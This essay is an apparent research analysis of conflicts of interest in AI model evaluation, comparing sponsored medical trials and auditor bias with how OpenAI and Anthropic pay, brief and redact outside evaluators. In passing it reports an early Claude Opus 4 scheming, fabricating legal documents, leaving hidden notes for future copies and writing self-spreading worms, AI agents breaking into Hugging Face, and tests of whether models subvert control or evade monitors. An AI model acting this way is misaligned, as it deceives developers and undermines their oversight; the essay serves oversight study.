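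Careless methods do not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation, following up patients and reporting the outcomes they had measured, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual checklists for judging a study miss some of the bias. A company can run a trial flawlessly but compare its drug with a weak treatment, much as an AI developer can give an honest reviewer an easy question.

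A more innocent possible explanation for the favourable results is that companies pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to think a product works. The comparisons are not randomised, so they cannot rule this out. But it doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often.

A separate Cochrane review compared systematic reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest. Systematic reviews gather and weigh all the studies on a question. Those with conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (a risk ratio of 1.98, from seven studies). There was no evidence that their results differed, but only two studies had checked.

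These reviews resemble the work of an AI evaluator who reads a developer's safety report and decides what it shows. If the pattern holds for AI, readers would need the results as well as the reviewer's conclusions, to check whether one supports the other. Medical researchers have had decades to agree on how to run a trial and measure its outcomes, and sponsorship still makes a difference. Reviewers of AI models have fewer such conventions, which probably leaves more room for a generous reading. However, nobody has a comparable collection of independent and sponsored AI assessments with which to measure the effect.

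### When the reviewer believes the flattering answer

A reviewer who weighs ambiguous evidence may sincerely come to believe what the client would like, unlike a pollution auditor who knowingly invents a reading. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

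In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five accounting problems for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an investor considering buying into it. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. They also tended to value the company's finances more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

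The effect was modest, but the auditors were under only modest pressure to favor the client. The client was imaginary, they earned nothing by pleasing it, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They had also recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and some worried that this reflected badly on them.

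Moore and colleagues studied what people privately believed, using 112 paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, plus an agent for each, and all four read the same information. After advising their clients on the price, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million figure from a panel of finance and accounting professors.

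The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. How the agents were rewarded (with a fixed fee, a share of the gains from the sale, or the chance of further work from the client) had no significant effect on their private estimates. The agents knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

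In a further experiment with 112 new volunteers, every agent received a fixed $9, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Agents could also bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% had estimates that close.

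A payment rule for honesty cannot correct this kind of error, because it rewards a reviewer for reporting what she believes. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% risk of a jailbreak, but working with the developer has led the virologist to believe 15%. Under the quadratic rule with k = $10,000, she expects to earn $225 more by reporting 15% than by reporting 30%. But if the risk really is 30%, reporting 15% costs her $225 on average. Raising k to $100,000 increases both amounts to $2,250, so her error costs her more, but she also has more reason, as she sees it, to report 15%.

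Higher stakes could help if they led a reviewer to look harder for her own mistakes. The volunteers had only a few dollars to gain from accuracy, and a professional with thousands at stake might take more care. Feedback on a long series of forecasts could also teach her that her estimates are too low. But neither works well if she doesn't suspect a bias or if nobody learns the answer. Peer prediction may make matters worse by rewarding reviewers whose judgments are all biased in the same direction.

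The difference between measuring and judging can reconcile the results from Gujarat and the laboratory. The audit firms knew how to take correct readings, and they took more of them once doing so was in their financial interest. The volunteers had no such procedure for valuing a company. Running a fixed test on an AI model is closer to the pollution auditors' task, while deciding whether a safety argument is convincing is closer to the volunteers'.

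The laboratory comparison probably exaggerates the problem in one way, because the agents had just helped a client bargain, whereas a developer asks a reviewer to find faults. But the agents had also seen their client's valuation before giving their own, and the two tended to rise and fall together. Someone reviewing an AI system who reads the developer's risk estimate first is in a similar position. As a precaution, she could write down her own estimate before reading the developer's, though for some judgements the developer's report is her main evidence.

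### Telling readers about the conflict

If neither the reviewer nor the payment rule can remove the bias, the developer can still tell readers who paid for the review, but disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In one experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins and earned more when those people guessed too high. Disclosing this arrangement led the advisers to exaggerate more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

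Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe two reasons why disclosing a conflict might make advice more biased. An adviser may feel less obliged to be impartial once the listener has been warned, or may exaggerate to offset the discount she expects the listener to apply. Suppose a virologist with ties to the developer believes a risk is 30% and would report 20% if nobody knew about those ties. After disclosing them, she reports 10%. A reader who adds five points to allow for the conflict arrives at 15%, which is further from her real belief than the 20% she would have reported without disclosure.

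Sah (2019) directly replicated the effect on advisers that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in a 2011 experiment, according to FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies. Like the original, the replication found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

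Other experiments found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found less biased advice when listeners received feedback and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang (2009) found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it in settings with strong professional norms, such as medicine. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to identify a liar. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. In Church and Kuang's, the system automatically punished every liar once a listener chose to impose sanctions. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in the dispute, but Church and Kuang acknowledge the limitation themselves.

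AI risk assessments look more like the original experiments on this point. If honest experts estimate the probability of a danger at between 2% and 30%, a reviewer who reports 5% can say that she believes it, and she may be right. Feedback and punishment work better for claims that someone can check.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could reduce people's trust in advice while making them feel more obliged to follow it, since refusing would harm the adviser's interests. According to Cain and Banker, this pressure weakens when people can quietly ignore the advice. Most readers of an AI assessment never meet the reviewer, so the effect should matter little to them, but it could matter to an official who works closely with the reviewer.

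Conflicts are still worth disclosing, because a regulator or insurer that knows about a reviewer's ties can refuse to rely on her. The people in the coin-jar experiments could not switch to an adviser without a conflict. Cain and Banker worry more that organisations will disclose conflicts they could have removed. It is much easier for a developer to add a sentence to a report than to give up the choice of reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat had to.

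## How AI developers pay outside evaluators today

Until recently, an outside evaluator usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Pressure for more access grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in mid-2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and in September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has almost as much access as an employee. She can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and question the people who make them.

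By the end of November, Anthropic was working with METR, the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings. The main terms are:

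| Arrangement | What the evaluator receives | Questions | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and outside testers (terms published November 2025) | Offer of a fee, free model use or both, whatever the results | Tester's own methods, or a review that OpenAI designs | OpenAI must approve in writing |
| Anthropic and Accenture (September 2026) | Funding from Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | No settled standard |
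| Anthropic and METR (October 2026) | No fee; access, equipment and workspace | METR's risk assessments | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (November 2026) | Access, tools and computing capacity | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control | OpenAI can ask for redactions; extra rules for what staff say |
| OpenAI and METR (November 2026) | No fee; access | METR's priorities within one training run | Disclosure period before publication |
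| OpenAI and Transluce (November 2026) | No fee; access, computing capacity and workspace | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire (November 2026) | Access to models' internal workings | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire publishes some findings as it goes |

### Fees, donations and free usage

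OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. The company argues that the field needs stable funding. The amount never depends on the results, but an assessor who wants another contract may still have a reason to please OpenAI.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Donations fund it, and METR's *Updates* for August 2026 reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's budget by withholding a fee. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

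With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for the access it needs to public models, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased one. Refusing a fee therefore removes one incentive that might influence METR's reports but doesn't reduce another, the need for continued access. Donors might also prefer certain findings. Someone who gives money because she fears an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the assessments they affect.

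Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a similar arrangement. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take money from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, which begins in early December. OpenAI will pay for computing capacity and provide devices and a temporary workspace. The two also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose that later assessment if it annoys OpenAI during the pilot, even though it isn't earning a fee.

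Apollo Research and Goodfire have closer ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research, including tests of OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme (covertly work against their developer). Apollo may now have to judge training methods that it helped to study, and if it judges them harshly, it could lose a research partnership that might matter more to it than any fee.

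*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that refuses such an offer isn't obviously desperate to please OpenAI, but if its owners think OpenAI might make a better one, they have more at stake in the relationship than the evaluation itself.

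### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and assess whether models act as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation, but that figure doesn't show what Anthropic will pay for a review.

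Anthropic and Accenture already did extensive business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a plan to give tens of thousands of Accenture developers access to its coding tool, Claude Code. By September 2026, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

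Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, and a report that Claude is dangerous might discourage them. Accenture also has a reason to look for faults, because its clients will suffer if Claude fails. That reason is stronger for faults that would disrupt a client's business than for dangers that would mostly harm other people.

A payment for accuracy would have to be very large to outweigh such interests. Suppose Accenture expects to make $500 million from its Claude business, and reporting no danger rather than certain danger would raise its chance of keeping that business by two percentage points, an outside gain of $10 million. Under the quadratic rule, a payer would have to offer up to $250 million to keep Accenture's report within two percentage points of its real belief.

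Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. In a pooled scheme, several developers would pay into a common fund, so no single developer would pay its own evaluator. Accenture would still have an interest in protecting its Claude business.

### What Anthropic means by independence

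A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic set out what it wants from evaluators. They should be experts in testing advanced models, including how such tests can go wrong. They should also be independent, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR easily passes the financial part of this test. Whether it passes the operational part is less clear, because it can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates. The same is true of any evaluator of unreleased models, so a strict reading of the test would disqualify them all. An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on each of them, and METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But if Anthropic denied it access, having access to a competitor's model wouldn't help it assess Claude.

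Accenture has so many other clients that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, so in that sense it isn't financially dependent on Anthropic. But an evaluator can want to keep a client happy without needing that client to survive. For example, a consultant who would lose a large bonus if one account closed has a strong interest in keeping that account, however secure her employer is. A test of financial dependence would detect this kind of interest only if it also counted the evaluator's other business with the developer.

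### Who chooses the questions and the access

Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI by default gives outside testers models that are ready or nearly ready for public release. When a test requires more, OpenAI may provide a version without safeguards or let testers read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biology used versions with and without safeguards.

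Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that even generous access to a finished model comes too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo notes that testing a final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose earlier in development. It calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

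*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment and space in its offices. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI limits what the team may see. The team will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, training data, test results and records from its monitoring systems.

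METR has more freedom within a narrower subject. OpenAI has chosen its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as the focus of METR's first assessment. METR decides which kinds of misbehaviour to look for and how. The two have also provisionally agreed on another assessment, which would test whether OpenAI's monitors can catch misbehaviour. METR had published its own proposal on that subject in October. When an evaluator publishes a proposal before agreeing on terms, readers can compare what it wanted to ask with what the developer let it ask.

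Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. It can also run some of its own tests. It has to ask for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. It states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

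NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. It seemed to her that only two of the four evaluators were free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack conversations. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

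That last rule could be more damaging than a missing document. Suppose an engineer thinks her team switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. She may be the only person who would tell the evaluators, and she can't do so without OpenAI learning that she wants to talk. In its reply to NPR, OpenAI said that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet.

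OpenAI also has some control over who takes part in the evaluation. It must approve each Transluce employee involved, and it can screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for denying someone access to trade secrets. But readers can't easily tell whether a developer has also used such screening to avoid a severe critic, unless the evaluator can publish how many people it proposed and why any were refused.

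### Who can remove evidence from a report

OpenAI's sample contract terms, published in 2025, allow assessors to publish research from their work only after OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract also treats anything an assessor discovers by using a model as confidential if OpenAI hasn't released that model by the proposed publication date. An assessor who finds a serious danger might therefore have to stay silent for as long as OpenAI withholds the model, even though withholding a dangerous model may be the right decision. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, with an exception for trade secrets.

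The newer agreements give evaluators more control. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how the arrangement worked in its first weeks. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

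Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Redaction had mattered much less in METR's report on four companies earlier in the year. METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Closer access probably explains some of the difference, since evaluators inside a company see more of its secrets and rely on them more. If so, embedded evaluators may reach better-informed conclusions that readers are less able to check.

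Readers need to know about redactions because the remaining evidence can mislead them. Suppose an evaluator has ten important findings, six suggesting that a model is dangerous and four suggesting that it is safe. If the developer removes four of the six as trade secrets, readers see two findings that suggest danger and four that suggest safety. If the evaluator can say that the redactions affected her conclusion, she can at least warn readers not to rely on the remaining evidence alone, though they still have to trust her judgement about the evidence they can't see.

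A second evaluator can check that judgement if it is allowed to see the unredacted material. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, assessing the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Nobody checks the redactions in this way when METR writes the report itself.

According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how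 it limits its conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. A manager who redacts an embarrassing result therefore can't hide it from the committee, but the public won't know whether the committee acted on it.

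OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also include conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and responsible disclosure periods. A responsible disclosure period gives a developer time to fix a weakness before an evaluator publishes it. A cool-off period could reduce the influence of a possible job offer if it keeps evaluators from quickly joining the developer they assessed.

### Which arrangements inform the public

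Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mostly private critique for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. As with other private critiques, Goodfire has less reason to flatter, but its involvement is not an independent judgement that OpenAI's models are safe.

Apollo's work at OpenAI and METR's assessment of Anthropic are both public assessments. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and the other on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. In both, Apollo will state which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI might learn useful things from the reports, but Apollo knows from the start that outsiders will read its conclusions.

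Transluce's work is public for released models and private for internal ones. A model's category could change, because OpenAI might release it after Transluce has tested it. METR's tests of monitoring systems also inform both the developer and the public. In the autumn of 2026, according to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI needed the details to fix weaknesses, and a published summary gave outsiders a general idea of how well the monitors worked.

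Accenture's role is harder to classify. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to inform the public better about risks, which would make their work a public assessment. But much of Accenture's planned work, such as testing safeguards, is also ordinary quality control. Until the parties agree on who may publish what, readers have little reason to give the work more weight than Anthropic's own tests.

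### Who pays for the evaluations developers cite

These agreements cover only a small part of the evidence that developers publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents that developers release with new models to describe their abilities and risks. It traces each evaluation in them to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 performed by anyone else.

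The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the evaluators' funding. This concentration matters even if none of the funders is a developer, because evaluators that seem independent of one another may rely on the same foundation. If that foundation changed its priorities, several of them could lose funding at once.

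The figures don't show how much influence each payment had. A brief test and a months-long investigation can each count as one evaluation, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how much of the evidence was internal. A high internal share is also unsurprising, since developers run many routine tests that nobody would pay an outsider to repeat. System cards include only what developers chose to cite, so the figures omit private critiques and any outside tests that a developer commissioned but left out.

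The researchers caution that they could map only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. The dispute over a mathematics test called FrontierMath shows how a funder can stay hidden.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of math problems that would take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch left the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch revised its paper that day to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned.

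The dispute began in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also revealed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to use them for training.

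Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50. If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, that would suggest OpenAI had improperly used the solutions it held. But the check is rough because 50 problems is a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone could easily move its score on them by 12 percentage points in either direction.

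Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the answers. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. That result isn't evidence of cheating either, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested the previous December, and Epoch used a newer set of problems and a different testing setup.

In this case, OpenAI paid for the test itself, and the correct answers didn't depend on what anyone at Epoch wanted OpenAI to hear. OpenAI's special access was the greater problem, because a developer that can read the answers has an advantage over its competitors even if the examiner is honest. A reader who had known about the access in December could have asked for a test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

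Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was funding a project and who would have access to their work. OpenAI's practice changed more slowly. One of the sample contract excerpts it published in November 2025 still classed the agreement's own terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by it would have needed permission to explain her working conditions. A year later, Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and Transluce will document those of its own work under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

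## Whether today's evaluators report unwelcome findings

Evaluators sometimes criticise the developers they work with, and developers have sometimes published the criticism. The safety document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo advised against using that version even inside Anthropic, because it schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had encountered.

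Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo added that these attempts would probably have failed in practice, a qualification that an evaluator who only wanted to alarm people would have left out.

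Anthropic attributed much of this behaviour to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it said later training had reduced. It then released a later version, apparently without asking Apollo to test it. The advice was easier for Anthropic to accept because it concerned a model still in training. Publishing the advice may even have helped the company's reputation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) also contained the company's first detailed assessment of a model's alignment, and Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic's full safety report with the late or missing reports for which critics had attacked Google and OpenAI.

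Apollo's tests for Anthropic aren't a clear case of an evaluator criticising a paying client, because it is unclear whether Anthropic paid. Anthropic had contracted with Apollo for the tests, which suggests a fee, but a contract can also cover unpaid work. Apollo's rule against pay that depends on results would have allowed a fixed fee.

A month earlier, METR, which takes no fee for such work, had said that it tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have improved the model's performance. This was mild criticism, but it implied that METR's scores were closer to a minimum than to the most o3 could do.

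### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report went further by examining the developer's argument as well as its model. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of what its models could do unaided had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

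METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that five of the 16 employees did not initially choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had obviously had something else in mind, but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought the model probably fell short of the threshold and one hadn't answered.

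The fifteen answers weren't very reassuring either, because "unlikely" meant any chance below 50%. The survey would have produced the same result whether all fifteen had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees give any percentage.

METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to help rule a higher level of danger in or out, and the table containing the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of those conversations. Even with a better survey, METR would have doubted the answers, because its own experiments with software developers had made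 it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

METR also pointed out a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR said progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. Because this evidence supported the main conclusion, METR graded none of the flaws as critical. On its scale, a flaw is "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, and "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty without changing that conclusion. Without the other evidence, METR would have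 asked for much more information and might have graded some of the flaws as critical. A reader who looked only at the grades could underestimate how weak Anthropic's argument was on its own.

METR published two versions of this review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. The original version covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make the expected changes and drops two complaints, one about the miscounted answer and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements in the survey question. METR finds the evidence inadequate in both versions, but it finds a significant problem with how Anthropic presented that evidence only in the original.

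METR recommends that readers use the original review. If it had published only the updated review, the miscount would have appeared in a footnote and an appendix. Showing the developer a draft is a good way to correct mistakes, but it can also remove criticism from the published review, even when everyone acts honestly. Readers who want to know how carefully Anthropic handled its evidence need to see what METR found before the corrections.

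Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report more favorably two months earlier, finding that it had generally represented the evidence clearly. That difference is some evidence that METR was judging each document on its quality rather than repeating a standard verdict.

### The speed of research at Anthropic

METR had access to much more information in its next major assessment, but readers received much less. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing capacity, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data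 analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have disliked this result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned that AI was speeding up the development of new AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Evidence that its models were improving twice as fast might worry regulators but attract investors.

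METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report is a better test of METR's candour. In August, the report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration.

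Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

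Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the analysis of benchmark scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The public evidence alone doesn't establish a figure near two, so readers who accept one have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, and METR's own team was not unanimous.

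Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets. They may have been necessary, and METR did publish its main conclusions. But in September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that conclusions alone aren't enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Even a reader who trusts METR completely can't learn from the redacted evidence how to do the next assessment better.

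METR also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing capacity between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the answer would have been embarrassing. METR reported, too, that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. Although METR received no fee, one of its evaluators had the prospect of a job at Anthropic. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

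### How much criticism never appears

These cases show that evaluators can publish criticism and keep working with the developer, but they are much weaker evidence of how often evaluators do so when they have something to criticise.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, another METR assessment of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to small improvements but didn't change their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but published reviews can't show how often developers use a veto, because a vetoed review doesn't get published. The May review had some protection against an unnoticed veto because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the February report.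 People could have noticed if no review had appeared.

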